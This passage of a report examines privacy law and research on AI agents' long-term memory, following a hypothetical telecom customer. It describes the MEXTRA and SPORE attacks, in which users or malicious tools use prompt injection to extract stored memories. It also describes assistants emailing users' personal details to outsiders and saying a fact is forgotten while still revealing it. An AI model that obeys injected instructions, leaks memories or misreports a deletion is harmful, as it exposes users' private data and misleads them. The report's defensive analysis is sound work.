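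The definition also covers the contents of a consumer's letters, emails and texts, except for messages addressed to the business. Ana's chat with the telecom company isn't sensitive on that ground, but an assistant that searched her inbox for the bill would be handling sensitive information in every message it opened.

Consumers have a right to limit how a business uses such information. After Ana makes a request, the company has at most 15 business days to stop using and disclosing the information for purposes not listed in the CPPA's regulations, and it must instruct its service providers to do the same. It can't require her to verify her identity first. It must generally wait at least 12 months before asking her to agree to the wider use again.

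The permitted purposes, however, are broad. They include providing services that an average consumer would expect, performing customer service on a business's behalf, and maintaining or improving the quality of a service. The right also doesn't apply to information that a business handles without aiming to infer characteristics about the consumer, such as a health condition typed into a website's search box to find articles. Ana's request would have an effect if the telecom company were using her hospital stay to judge her reliability or to target advertising, but not if it used the stay only to arrange the payment plan.

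A business may make short-term, transient use of sensitive information, provided it doesn't build a profile or "otherwise alter the consumer's experience outside the current interaction". An agent that keeps nothing about Ana after the chat closes can meet this condition. Persistent memory is meant to change later interactions, so a company that uses it would have to rely on another permitted purpose, probably customer service. That purpose covers only uses that are reasonably necessary and proportionate, which is the same test the company already had to pass.

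The California Attorney General concluded in a 2022 opinion that consumers have a right to know the inferences a business generates internally about them, unless the business can demonstrate that a statutory exception applies. WilmerHale's *California Office of the Attorney General Clarifies What Constitutes an Inference* (2022) summarises the two conditions: the inference must derive from personal information, and the business must use it to create a profile. The inference that Ana is "likely to miss further payments" meets the first condition, and it meets the second if the agent consults it when deciding how to treat her.

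The opinion is advisory and doesn't bind courts. If they follow it, Ana could ask to see the guess and a mistaken summary such as "customer has ongoing health problems". She might not be able to have these inferences erased, because the right to delete covers information the business collected from her.

### The firm that supplies the agent

Many companies rent their customer-service agent from a specialist, which may also host the memory store. That supplier's legal status depends heavily on its contract. Under the definitions that AGORA reproduces, a service provider processes personal information on behalf of a business under a written contract. The contract must forbid the provider to sell or share the information, use it for purposes the contract doesn't specify, use it outside the direct relationship with that business, or combine it with information from elsewhere, apart from permitted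 exceptions. A third party is anyone other than the business the consumer is dealing with, its service providers and its contractors, whose contract terms are very similar to those of service providers.

A supplier without such a contract can't be a service provider. The CPPA says that giving it personal information may then count as selling or sharing, and Ana would have the right to opt out. A sale doesn't require a cash payment, since the statute also covers "other valuable consideration". If the supplier offered the telecom company a discount in return for permission to train its own separate products on the transcripts, the discount would very likely count as consideration and the supplier as a third party.

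The contract must also name specific purposes and can't just refer to the agreement as a whole. If the supplier sends Ana's messages to a language model run by another firm, it needs a contract with that firm on the same terms. The telecom company should then check what happens in practice, because a business that never enforces its contract or uses its right to audit may be unable to argue that it had no reason to suspect a violation.

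### One supplier for a telecom company and a bank

A supplier may not combine or update the information it collected for one client with information from another source, or from its own dealings with the consumer, unless the CCPA or the regulations expressly permit it. But it may use a client's information internally to build or improve the services it provides to that client, even if the contract doesn't mention this, as long as it doesn't use the information "to perform services on behalf of another person". Under the GDPR, a processor may generally act only on the controller's documented instructions, so a supplier in Valencia couldn't assume it had the same permission.

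Suppose Ana's telecom company and her bank rent agents from the same supplier, which is a service provider to both. The example follows information from the telecom company to the bank because the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, rather than the CCPA, governs much of what a bank holds about its retail customers.

| What the supplier does | Would California's rules allow it? |
|---|---|
| Uses Ana's telecom memories on the telecom company's calls | Yes, for the purposes in the contract |
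| Merges her telecom and bank memories into one profile | No, it combines two clients' information |
| Lets the bank's agent search her telecom memories | No, it uses one client's information to serve another |
| Learns from telecom transcripts that its agent misreads dates, and corrects the software for every client | Yes, as an improvement to its service |
| Blocks an internet address at the bank after an attack from it on the telecom agent | Yes, to prevent malicious activity |
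| Gives the bank's agent the lesson "Offer a payment plan when illness caused the missed payment" | Probably, if nobody could link the lesson to Ana |
| Trains a model on telecom transcripts and runs it for the bank | Unclear |

The CPPA illustrates the limit with examples from email marketing and shipping. In both, a supplier may pass on what it has learned from personal information, but not the information itself. An email marketing firm may study how one client's customers respond to messages and use the findings to improve the service it offers everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send another client's messages. A shipping firm may use the addresses its clients provide, and its experience of delivering to them, to identify faulty addresses, but it may not compile them to advertise for another business.

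A lesson about payment plans drawn from hundreds of calls seems to be permitted. But the supplier would have broken the rule, even without copying any records, if the lesson still identified Ana.

The trained model is harder to classify because it may contain both what the supplier learned and the sentences it learned from. Under the statute, an AI system that can output personal information is one of the formats in which that information can exist. If the model could reproduce Ana's sentence about the hospital, running it for the bank would arguably use her information to serve another client. Otherwise, the model would resemble the improved email service. The supplier would have to test whether the model could reproduce the sentence, and failing to extract it wouldn't prove that nobody else could.

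The regulations also don't make clear whether the supplier may pool transcripts from both clients to find faults. The permission to improve services doesn't mention pooling, and the general rule forbids combining without express permission, but the shipping example refers to addresses from several clients. A cautious supplier could analyse each client's transcripts separately and combine only its findings. Even then, the use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. If invented conversations would reveal the date error equally well, the supplier has little reason to search real ones that mention customers' illnesses.

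### Risk assessments now, automated decisions from January

Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to assess the risks before it starts certain kinds of processing. These include processing sensitive personal information, so a new agent that saves customers' health details needs an assessment before it is used. They also include automated processing that infers traits such as a consumer's health, economic situation or reliability from her presence in a sensitive location, and the CPPA lists hospitals as sensitive locations. The agency probably had phone tracking in mind, but the wording seems to cover an agent that concludes from Ana's hospital stay that she will pay late. Training a system to recognise emotions, perhaps from callers' voices, also requires an assessment.

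Companies have until 31 December 2027 to finish assessing processing that they began before 2026 and have continued since. By 1 April 2028, they must send the agency certain information about the assessments they did in 2026 and 2027, chiefly the number of assessments, the kinds of information involved and a signed attestation. They must hand over the full reports only if the agency or the attorney general asks for them, and then within 30 days.

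The report must set out the purpose of the processing, the minimum information needed for it, the retention periods and the planned safeguards. "To improve our services" is not an acceptable purpose. The assessment must compare the harm to consumers' privacy with the benefits, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits. A company must also update its assessment within 45 days of a material change, which could include switching an agent from session-only to long-term memory.

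The regulations list federated learning, differential privacy and trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that isolate a computation from the rest of the machine, among the safeguards a company may consider. The list gives these techniques some official recognition but sets no standard for them. A company that trains a model by federated learning still has to explain which harm the method reduces, and it can't use that explanation to justify a separate database of Ana's conversations.

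From 1 January 2027, the duties for automated decisions apply when a business uses technology to make a "significant decision" about a consumer without meaningful human involvement. Significant decisions include providing or denying financial services, and the CPPA expressly counts installment payment plans among those services. The definition isn't limited to lenders, so it probably covers a telecom agent that grants or refuses Ana's plan on its own. Having an employee review the agent's recommendation would take the decision outside the rules only if the employee understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

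From January, the company would have to tell Ana beforehand that it uses the technology for this decision, and let her opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. If she asked, it would also have to explain how the system processed her information to reach its output.

This last duty makes minimisation harder. If the agent reads stored memories before it decides, the company may need to know months later which ones were in the prompt, so it has a reason to keep detailed logs that a careful operator would otherwise delete. The company could avoid much of this problem by following the AEPD's suggestion that remembered personal details should not influence certain decisions. A decision made by a fixed rule, based on the amount owed and the payment history, would still be automated, but the company could explain it without keeping a copy of everything the agent remembered about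 Ana.

These dates look fairly settled. CPPA's *Laws & Regulations* lists no formal proposals for new rules, although the agency has gathered preliminary comments on notices and on making privacy rights easier to use.

### Penalties for reusing and keeping data

California's attorney general has brought two cases that bear on agent memory, although neither concerned an AI agent. In July 2025, the health information website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle one of them. According to WilmerHale's *California AG Issues Largest Monetary Penalty in Most Recent CCPA Enforcement Action* (2025), the state's investigation found that Healthline had disclosed sensitive health-related information to advertisers without meeting the CCPA's requirements. The complaint also alleged that Healthline used personal information in ways inconsistent with the purposes for which it was collected.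 Kelley Drye's *California AG focuses on contracts, opt-outs, and consumer disclosures in Healthline settlement* adds that Healthline's contracts with service providers and third parties allegedly lacked data protection terms. A telecom company that hired an agent supplier on a standard software contract could also fail to include those terms.

The second case is closer to the problem of a memory store that keeps too much data. On 8 May 2026, the state announced a $12.75 million settlement with General Motors, subject to court approval. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls it the largest CCPA penalty to date and the state's first data minimisation case. GM collected drivers' location and driving data through OnStar, its connected-car service. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* reports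 that GM kept the data long after using it to run the service, then sold it to data brokers that intended to resell it for use in setting insurance rates. GM's privacy policy had said that it didn't sell such data. The sales reportedly brought in about $20 million nationwide, more than the penalty, though the penalty concerned only Californians.

GM's conduct was much worse than leaving a record of a hospital stay in a memory store, and other companies can't learn from a settlement how a court would apply the minimisation rule to unsold data. The case is still relevant because GM could not have sold the old records if it had deleted them. A telecom company with years of transcripts might be similarly tempted to use them for a new AI product.

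The law firm Akin, in *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date*, advises companies to review and update their privacy disclosures before they repurpose existing data for AI. But an updated notice may not be enough for Ana's April transcript. The CPPA judges whether a new purpose is compatible partly by what consumers expected when the business collected their information. If the new use fails that test, the company needs Ana's consent.

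## What commercial assistants store, show and leak

Ana can correct a memory or object to it only if she knows it exists. Many assistants have a settings page that lists what they have saved about the user. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested whether that list is complete. In June and July 2026, they audited the free versions of five assistants, none of them a customer-support agent: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

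### How the audit worked

The researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 personal attributes, such as a medical condition, an income and a mother's maiden name. They chose rare values, so an assistant that later produced one had almost certainly taken it from the account's history. A program then posed as these people in chats with each assistant. In the ordinary conversations, the invented user mentioned the details while asking for help with something else and never asked the assistant to remember them. In a second set, the user pasted a document that happened to contain words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite.

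To isolate the saved memories, the researchers deleted the chat history. They then looked for the 83 attributes by reading the memory page, asking the assistant an open question about what it remembered, and asking about each attribute by name. They counted an attribute as stored if it turned up at least once by any of these methods. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels for 99% of 500 sampled responses.

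The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method found after the ordinary conversations. Some figures are calculated from the averages and gaps that Jarin and colleagues report.

| Assistant | Memory page | Open question | Question about each attribute | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
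| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |

On average, questions about individual attributes recovered about 18 more of the 83 attributes than the memory page showed. This gap of 21 percentage points is given as "around 20%" in the paper's abstract. The pages showed only about half of what those questions recovered. Claude's gap was zero, but its page was still incomplete. It listed 21 attributes, while the three methods together found 26.

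Some of the gap may come from inference rather than hidden storage. An assistant that has saved "moved in with her husband" can infer that the user is married even though the page has no entry for marital status. The researchers also couldn't see inside the products to rule out that remnants of the deleted chat history supplied some answers. In either case, a user who relied on the page would underestimate what the assistant could use. Asking the assistant directly can also miss information it has. In one test, Copilot said it had no birth date for the user, then revealed the date in response to a less direct request.

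The assistants stored sensitive details as well as trivial ones. ChatGPT retained 91% of the health attributes. According to OpenAI's documentation, as Dash and colleagues describe it, ChatGPT should not save health information unless the user explicitly asks, but 35% of the real users in their study had health-related memories. Claude stored the fewest attributes overall but kept all the financial ones.

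The pasted documents raised Copilot's total from 40% to 65% and Claude's from 31% to 47%, while Replika's fell from 59% to 47%. Claude saved no identifiers, such as phone numbers and legal names, after the ordinary conversations, but saved half of them after the conversations with pasted documents. The word "remember" in an old email evidently worked somewhat like a request from the user. If Ana pasted a message from her brother Luis into a support chat, the agent might save details that neither of them meant it to keep.

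Two invented people can't represent all users, and these products change quickly. Meta AI and Perplexity both dropped long-term memory during the study. The finding that a memory page can omit much of what an assistant can recall doesn't depend on the exact percentages, which will become outdated.

### What a customer is entitled to see

Under the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, Ana can find out whether a company is processing data about her and obtain access to that data, as the law firm Timelex explains. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), the right exists so that people can check whether the processing is lawful and the data accurate, which makes it easier to have data corrected or erased. A memory page that leaves out half the entries defeats that purpose, because Ana can't ask the company to correct a summary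 she has never seen.

However, the audit does not show that any of the five companies violated Article 15, because the researchers only compared settings pages with answers in a chat. They did not test how the companies respond to formal access requests. Such a request covers everything the company holds about a person, and the company normally has a month to answer. ChatGPT users who made these requests for Dash and colleagues' study received files containing the text of each memory as the system saved it. A formal request can therefore reveal more than the settings page, but few people will make one before deciding which memories to delete.

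Ana's telecom company can't answer an access request by asking its agent what it remembers. The open question revealed only 26 attributes in ChatGPT, while the three methods together found 67. An employee should instead search the store, the summaries and the logs by Ana's customer number, and by her name in case an entry lacks the number.

The company may also have to provide the entries themselves. Mondaq's *Some Useful Clarifications on Right of Access Under GDPR* quotes a ruling that people can obtain extracts from databases when these are essential for exercising their rights effectively. If the company told Ana only that it held "notes about billing", she would not discover that one of them contained the false statement "customer has ongoing health problems". The company must also consider other people's rights, so it might have to remove details about Luis before showing her the note.

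California's right to know is similarly broad. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) notes that consumers can request the "specific pieces" of personal information that a business has collected. A list of categories or an incomplete memory page would therefore not fully answer such a request. The company also has to verify who is asking, since otherwise the agent could leak Ana's file to anyone holding her phone.

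### One store for all customers

A company can also reveal an accurate record to the wrong person. The risk is greatest when an agent keeps everybody's interaction records in one store and retrieves old ones as worked examples. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested what an ordinary user could extract from such a store by sending messages to the agent, with no access to its database or code. In the attack, called MEXTRA, the user asks for the retrieved examples instead of help with a task. The user also asks for them in a form that suits the agent's normal output, because an agent that only fills in search boxes, for example, can't print a list.

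The researchers tested an agent that answers clinicians' questions about health records and another that shops online. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each had 200 past requests in memory. Thirty attacking messages, each tried up to three times, extracted 50 requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

The application retrieves only a few past requests, *k*, for each message, so *n* messages can expose at most *n* × *k* of them. The researchers therefore measured efficiency as

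E = (number of different requests extracted) / (n × k)

The health agent retrieved four requests at a time, which gives 50 / (30 × 4), or 0.42. The shopping agent retrieved three, which gives 26 / (30 × 3), or 0.29. Most of the shortfall came from repetition, as the 30 messages retrieved only 55 different requests from the health agent's memory. The attack obtained 50 of those 55, so the model itself offered little protection once another user's request was in its prompt.

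The design of the search greatly affected how many stored requests leaked. The health agent originally matched requests by their spelling. Switching it to embeddings reduced the number of extracted requests from 50 to between 20 and 27 for two embedding models, though the best choice of model varied between agents. Retrieving more examples at a time exposed more of the store. A larger store leaked more requests but a smaller share of them, 59 out of 500 compared with 31 out of 50.

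These numbers apply to agents that do not separate users at all, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. To separate users, an application labels every memory with a user identifier and searches only the memories of the person who has signed in. If the telecom company did this, an attacker using this method could retrieve only their own records.

A shared store can also leak without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant in a medical practice that stores notes about one patient's diabetes. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and uses them in its reply. The researchers froze the memories of several agents after different numbers of tasks, asked each frozen copy the same questions, and compared the answers with those of an agent that had no memory. Violations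 caused by memory tended to become more common as the store grew. The researchers chose many of the questions because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the results show a trend but not how often such leaks happen in practice.

The medical example also shows why the company has to decide carefully whom it counts as a "user". The assistant's users are the practice's staff, so separating memory by employee would still store together the notes on every patient one receptionist dealt with. A telecom company whose employees use an agent to handle calls should therefore separate memory by customer.

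### A separate store for each customer

Separating memories by user stops one customer from searching another's, but an agent can still disclose its own customer's memories to an outsider. Agents often call external tools, for example to check an address or book an engineer's visit, and they may include stored details in what they send. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what a malicious tool could collect from these calls. In the study, the attacker publishes a tool that somebody connects to an agent. The attacker can change how the tool behaves afterwards but can't read the agent's prompts or database.

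The attack, called SPORE, exploits the way many agents search memory automatically whenever new text arrives, including a tool's reply. The tool first gets the agent to accept an instruction to send the tool whatever the agent retrieves. That instruction stays in the conversation, so each later reply from the tool can contain only a topic. The application retrieves Ana's memories on that topic and the agent passes them to the tool. Earlier attacks put the instruction and the topic in the same message, which made the search less precise. The best of those attacks, when adapted to work through a tool, extracted 30% of the store.

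SPORE extracted 80% of a store of 200 medical conversations from an agent running on GPT-5-mini. The researchers treat that setting as an upper bound because the agent called the malicious tool 200 times, far more often than most tools would be called. It is an upper bound only on the attacker's opportunities, since the share extracted rose to 90.5% when the agent retrieved six memories at a time instead of three.

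More restricted attacks still extracted much of the store. When users called the tool only occasionally but continued the same conversation afterwards, SPORE extracted 14% of the store after one call and 47% after 20. In another test, the tool planted its instruction in long-term memory, where later questions could reactivate it in new sessions. A single call followed by 200 everyday questions exposed 76.5%. The questions' similarity to the planted text helped the attack, but dissimilar questions still exposed 42%.

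The researchers also tested two commercial platforms for building agents, Dify and Coze, using their own accounts and test data.

| Platform | Frequent calls to the tool | Occasional calls, same conversation | One call, new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dify | 53.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% |
| Coze | 60.5% | 67.5% | 29.5% |

The results are mostly lower than in the laboratory, but they show that the attack can work on agents the researchers didn't build. Somebody has to connect the malicious tool first, and a victim might notice something wrong, since the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the users' questions in the test that reached 80%.

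Newer models may also better resist prompt injection, the technique SPORE relies on, which hides instructions in text that an agent reads. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. This improvement suggests that the success rates for GPT-5-mini may overstate the danger to an agent running on a current model. But OpenAI's figure comes from different tests, so a company can't use it to calculate SPORE's success rate against a newer model.

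An agent can also expose what it remembers about its user through ordinary tools such as email. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to an outside address, using requests designed to draw out personal details. They counted a detail as leaked only if it appeared in the email but not in the current conversation. Gemini revealed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and treatment after a miscarriage. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%, but identifiers leaked much less, at about 10%. The demonstration covered one product with all memory switched on, so it shows that such leaks are possible but not how common they are.

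### Facts that the customer never stated

Suppose Ana asks the support agent in May not to call on Tuesday afternoons. In June she complains about poor reception in a building she visits every Tuesday, and in July she pastes in directions that identify the building as a kidney clinic. No single message shows that she is a patient there, but an agent that retrieves all three might tell an engineer that Ana is unavailable on Tuesdays because of her treatment, when the engineer only needs to know that she is unavailable.

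Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a benchmark called MemJoin to measure this risk. Each of its 288 invented cases spreads the evidence for a sensitive fact over several sessions. The fact links a person to a service, a place and a date, such as a repayment appointment at a particular advice centre. The researchers used language models to check that the complete history supported the fact but no single session did. They then gave the agent an ordinary task that didn't require the fact, with an instruction not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need.

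The disclosure rate ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across six memory systems, all tested with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each case ran three times and counted as disclosed if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, place and date. The rate was 22.9% when the model received the full conversations and zero when it received no history.

Memory systems disclosed less than the full transcripts did, partly because they failed to save or retrieve some of the evidence. But 15 of the 40 cases disclosed with A-Mem, a system that organises memories as linked notes, were not disclosed with the full transcripts. Condensing and linking records can apparently make a connection easier to see.

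Replacing the names and code prefixes that tied different records to the same person reduced disclosure. In the 207 cases compared, where the service, place and date all remained visible, A-Mem's disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7%, and that of another system, MemGPT, fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. A filter that checks each memory separately for sensitive words would miss the risk created by links between records.

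The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models judged the answers, and the main model was not very capable, meeting the standard for completing the task in only 13.5% to 20.1% of cases. The researchers repeated the test with other models, none larger than 31 billion parameters, and found some disclosure with every combination of model and memory system, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%. More capable models might recognise the risk more often, but might also connect the evidence better.

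Inference also complicates the rights of access. If the agent infers that Ana is a kidney patient only while composing a reply, the store has no entry for this that the company could disclose. The inference may be recorded only in the transcript or a log, which is another reason to search both when she makes an access request.

### What the defences cost

Yang and colleagues tried five defences, each on its own. The table shows the results for A-Mem.

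| Defence | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed | Answers refusing all or part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Removing links between records | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| Checking the answer with a second model | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

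The instructions roughly halved disclosure with MemGPT but made no clear difference with A-Mem. Masking personal details prevented disclosure but left the agent unable to do most of its work. When links were removed, refusals doubled and answers became less helpful on tasks that depended on the content of the memories, although the losses in the table look small.

Checking answers with a second model appears to improve both privacy and usefulness, though much of the gain in usefulness comes from the scoring, which counted some tasks as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal information. Completion didn't improve in the same way on tasks that depended on content. The second model also received a description of what the agent was allowed to reveal in each task. A telecom company would have to write such rules for its own tasks, which is feasible for booking an engineer but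 harder for open conversation.

Defences that rely on language were weaker against a deliberate attacker. Gao and colleagues found that using a second model to screen the tool's replies cut SPORE's extraction rate from 80% to 54%. Adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt cut it to 32.5%, which would still expose about a third of a customer's memories. *MemPrivacy* concludes that prompts, filters and refusals by themselves are not enough to protect long-term memory.

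Other designs act before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether the retrieved memories will cause a violation. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in two sets of tests. A company would also need to know how often the monitor interrupted harmless replies, since one that blocked everything would catch every violation. *DP-MemView* (2026) applies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much protected data can change the probability of any output. It sets that limit at the interface where the agent reads its memory and adds up the effect over a series of replies, so that many small hints can't together reveal more than the limit allows. The guarantee covers only the protected attributes and only what passes through that interface.

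A company that measures only leaks can easily overlook a loss of usefulness. Lin and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a stricter policy for recalling memories reduced leakage but also made the agent withhold information it was allowed to share. An agent that protected Ana's payment plan by refusing to discuss it even with her would serve her poorly.

### Separation by user and the duty of security

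Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors, here the telecom company and the supplier that hosts its agent, to provide a level of security appropriate to the risk. They must take account of the state of the art, the cost of a measure, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. They do not have to prevent every conceivable leak, but a store that contains health information needs stronger measures than one that contains only contact preferences.

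| Failure | Does separation by customer prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Another customer gets the agent to reveal Ana's records | Yes, if the application filters by customer before it searches |
| Ana's details appear by accident in a reply to another customer | Yes, if they are only in her own store |
| A malicious tool collects memories while Ana uses the agent | No |
| The agent includes Ana's memories in an email to an outsider | No |
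| The agent infers an illness from several of Ana's sessions | No |
| Somebody else signs in to Ana's account | No |
| The memory page omits some of what the agent can recall | No |

Keeping customers' data separate also can't protect information that the company itself passes between customers, either as shared lessons or through updates to a common model. An attacker may be able to reconstruct personal data from those updates.

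Separating customers' records is an inexpensive safeguard against the first two failures in the table, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The application should take the customer's identity from the sign-in system, never from what somebody types in the chat. A company that let its agent search all customers' raw records, years after researchers had demonstrated the danger, would struggle to show that its security was appropriate. Encrypting the database would not excuse it, because the application decrypts the records before giving them to the model.

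Gao and colleagues recommend that platforms classify memories by sensitivity and give each tool only those it is authorised to receive. They did not test this, but the principle is sound because ordinary code can enforce it whatever the model outputs. For a tool that books an engineer, the application could reject anything except an address, a date and a phone number. Free-text fields weaken the protection because an agent can write "recently in hospital" in a box marked "notes". The inference problem calls for dividing memories by purpose, as the AEPD recommends. This would keep Ana's complaint about reception out of a conversation about her bill, but it would not help if all the clues came from the same case.

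Article 32 also mentions regular testing of security measures. The telecom company could adapt the method of Jarin and colleagues by adding a fictional customer with rare details to a test copy of its system. Its staff could then check whether those details reached a second customer's account, a test tool or an outside email address. They should repeat the check whenever the company changes the model, connects a new tool or alters what the agent saves, because earlier results may no longer hold.

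## A deletion request followed through a memory store

By September, Ana has paid off her plan. She tells the telecom company's agent to delete everything it has stored about her, especially the hospital stay. Separate stores and access rules have kept other customers from accessing that record, but the company still holds it in several forms.

### The right to deletion in the EU and California

Article 17 of the GDPR sets out the right to erasure, Article 12 sets the deadlines, and Article 19 requires the controller to notify anyone who received the data. In California, the CCPA creates the right to deletion, and the CPPA's regulations supply most of the procedure.

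| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Personal data about Ana, whatever their source | Personal information the business collected from Ana |
| Condition | One of six grounds must apply | None, but exceptions are broad |
| Deadline | Without undue delay, with an answer within one month, or three if the request is complex | Confirmation within 10 business days and an answer within 45 days, or 90 with an extension |
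| Main exceptions | Legal obligations under EU or national law, legal claims, free expression, public health, research | Providing a requested service, security, repairing errors, legal obligations, expected internal uses |
| Notice to others | Every recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Service providers and contractors, and usually firms that bought the data or received it for advertising |
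| Backups | No special rule | Deletion can wait until the business restores the backup or next uses it commercially |

Ana will usually have a ground for erasure under Article 17. The company stored her hospital stay without her explicit consent, and unlawful processing is one of the six grounds. It stores her preference for evening calls on the basis of its legitimate interests, so she can object, and the company must then erase the preference unless it has compelling reasons to keep it. Accounting law will require the company to keep the payment history for some years. The company could keep the transcript for a legal claim, but that is hard to argue once she has paid and nobody disputes the plan. If it refuses any part of her request, it has a month to explain why and tell her where she can complain.

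California law gives Ana a right to deletion, with exceptions that apply only if keeping the information is reasonably necessary. The exception most useful to an operator of agents covers solely internal uses that match what the consumer expects from the relationship, and a company might argue that customers expect its agent to remember them. But the plan is finished, so the company doesn't need to keep the record of the hospital stay. If an exception covers some of Ana's information, the company must delete the rest and use what it keeps only for the purpose of that exception.

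Both laws require the company to notify its suppliers. Under the GDPR, recipients include processors as well as independent firms, so the notice should reach the agent's supplier and any booking tool that received Ana's details. She can also ask the company who received them. In California, a service provider must pass the notice on to its own subcontractors.

### Does California's right reach the agent's guesses?

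The GDPR covers the inference "likely to miss further payments" because it is personal data about Ana. The CCPA's right to delete covers information that the business "has collected from the consumer", whereas the company's own model produced this prediction.

A court would probably conclude that the company may keep a genuine inference. The clause setting out the business's duty gives some support to a wider reading of the deletion right, because it refers to deleting "the consumer's personal information" from the business's records without repeating the words about collection. But it also refers back to the consumer's request, which the statute defines by the narrower wording. A court could not reasonably let the company keep "Customer missed the March payment because she was in hospital", because that is Ana's own information reworded by a model.

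The mistaken summary "customer has ongoing health problems" falls between these cases, since it mixes what Ana said with what the model added. Ana can also ask the company to correct it, because California's right to correct covers inaccurate information that a business maintains, whatever its source. The regulations let the company delete the disputed item instead if doing so does not harm her. The right to correct helps less with a prediction, which is hard to prove wrong. The company still must not keep either the summary or the prediction longer than necessary.

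### Asking the agent to forget

Ana made her deletion request in the chat. The GDPR doesn't require such a request to take a particular form. Under California's regulations, a business that receives one through a channel it hasn't designated must either treat it as valid or explain how to submit it properly. The company therefore can't ignore Ana's request just because she sent it to an agent.

Agents handle these messages badly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with up to three language models on 135 requests to forget something, placed in 50 invented conversation histories. Each history had a copy without the requests, so that a system got no credit for forgetting a fact it had never stored. To pass, a system had to stop revealing the fact even under attack, keep unrelated memories and, in most cases, still be able to learn similar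 facts. No system passed on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

That standard is strict, because one wrong answer about an unrelated fact means the whole request counts as failed. But the systems also did poorly on plain questions about the deleted fact. The best system answered 40.6% of these correctly, and Mem0, a widely used open-source system, answered 8.5% correctly with one of the models. Most of the systems had no way to delete a stored memory in response to a chat message. The simplest one saved the request like any other message, so Ana's request to forget the hospital would have become another record of it. LangMem can delete memories, but it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

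*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports similar gaps in commercial assistants. After a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories, Copilot said it would not retain the fact, but mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the user's own messages about living in Paris left replies from which the city could be inferred. These are single demonstrations and do not show how often deletion fails.

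The telecom company's agent should therefore recognise the request and hand it to ordinary software that verifies Ana's identity, runs the deletion and reports the outcome. The agent should not confirm anything until that report arrives.

### Deleting the original and leaving the summary

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* measured what remains after a deletion when a store holds both original messages and summaries. Its test application saves material after each session and retrieves *k* entries for each question. The researchers compared three ways of storing a conversation: the user's original messages, a list of key personal facts, and a one-sentence summary of each session.

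They took 500 chat histories from a public benchmark and planted three secrets in each. A secret was a random code, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, which the user described as a private session token. With about 5.6 billion possible codes, a model that repeated one had almost certainly got it from memory. The researchers asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as developers who wanted a dump of its memory. They then calculated

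extraction rate = (planted codes repeated exactly) / (planted codes)

With Google's Gemma 3 12B model, the extraction rate fell from 0.73 for original messages to 0.29 for key facts, averaged over three values of *k*. Recall, the agent's score on ordinary questions about the user, fell much less, from 0.57 to 0.52. A stricter count of individual facts, taken at *k* = 3, fell from 0.46 to 0.45. Results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini were similar, as extraction fell from 0.70 to 0.28 and recall from 0.59 to 0.54.

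These figures are weak evidence about health information, because a summariser tends to drop random codes, which mean nothing, and keep facts it can put in other words. The study's breakdown for Gemma supports this. Recall of facts that can be paraphrased barely changed under summarisation (0.44 to 0.43), while recall of exact strings fell from 0.40 to 0.37 with key-fact summaries and to 0.32 with one-sentence summaries. Ana's hospital stay is easy to paraphrase and looks important, so a key-fact summary would probably keep it.

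The deletion test compared five procedures. The first, a control, deleted nothing. The second removed the code from the original messages only, without recomputing their embeddings. The third also recomputed the embeddings and rewrote the affected summaries from the cleaned text. The fourth removed the code from both messages and summaries and dropped any entry left empty. The fifth replaced the code everywhere with a redaction marker. The table shows how often the code could still be extracted from whichever layer leaked more. The last three procedures share a column because their results were identical.

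| Store and model | No deletion | Original text only | Summaries treated as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages, Gemma | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts, Gemma | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One-sentence summaries, Gemma | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Original messages, GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 0% | 0% |
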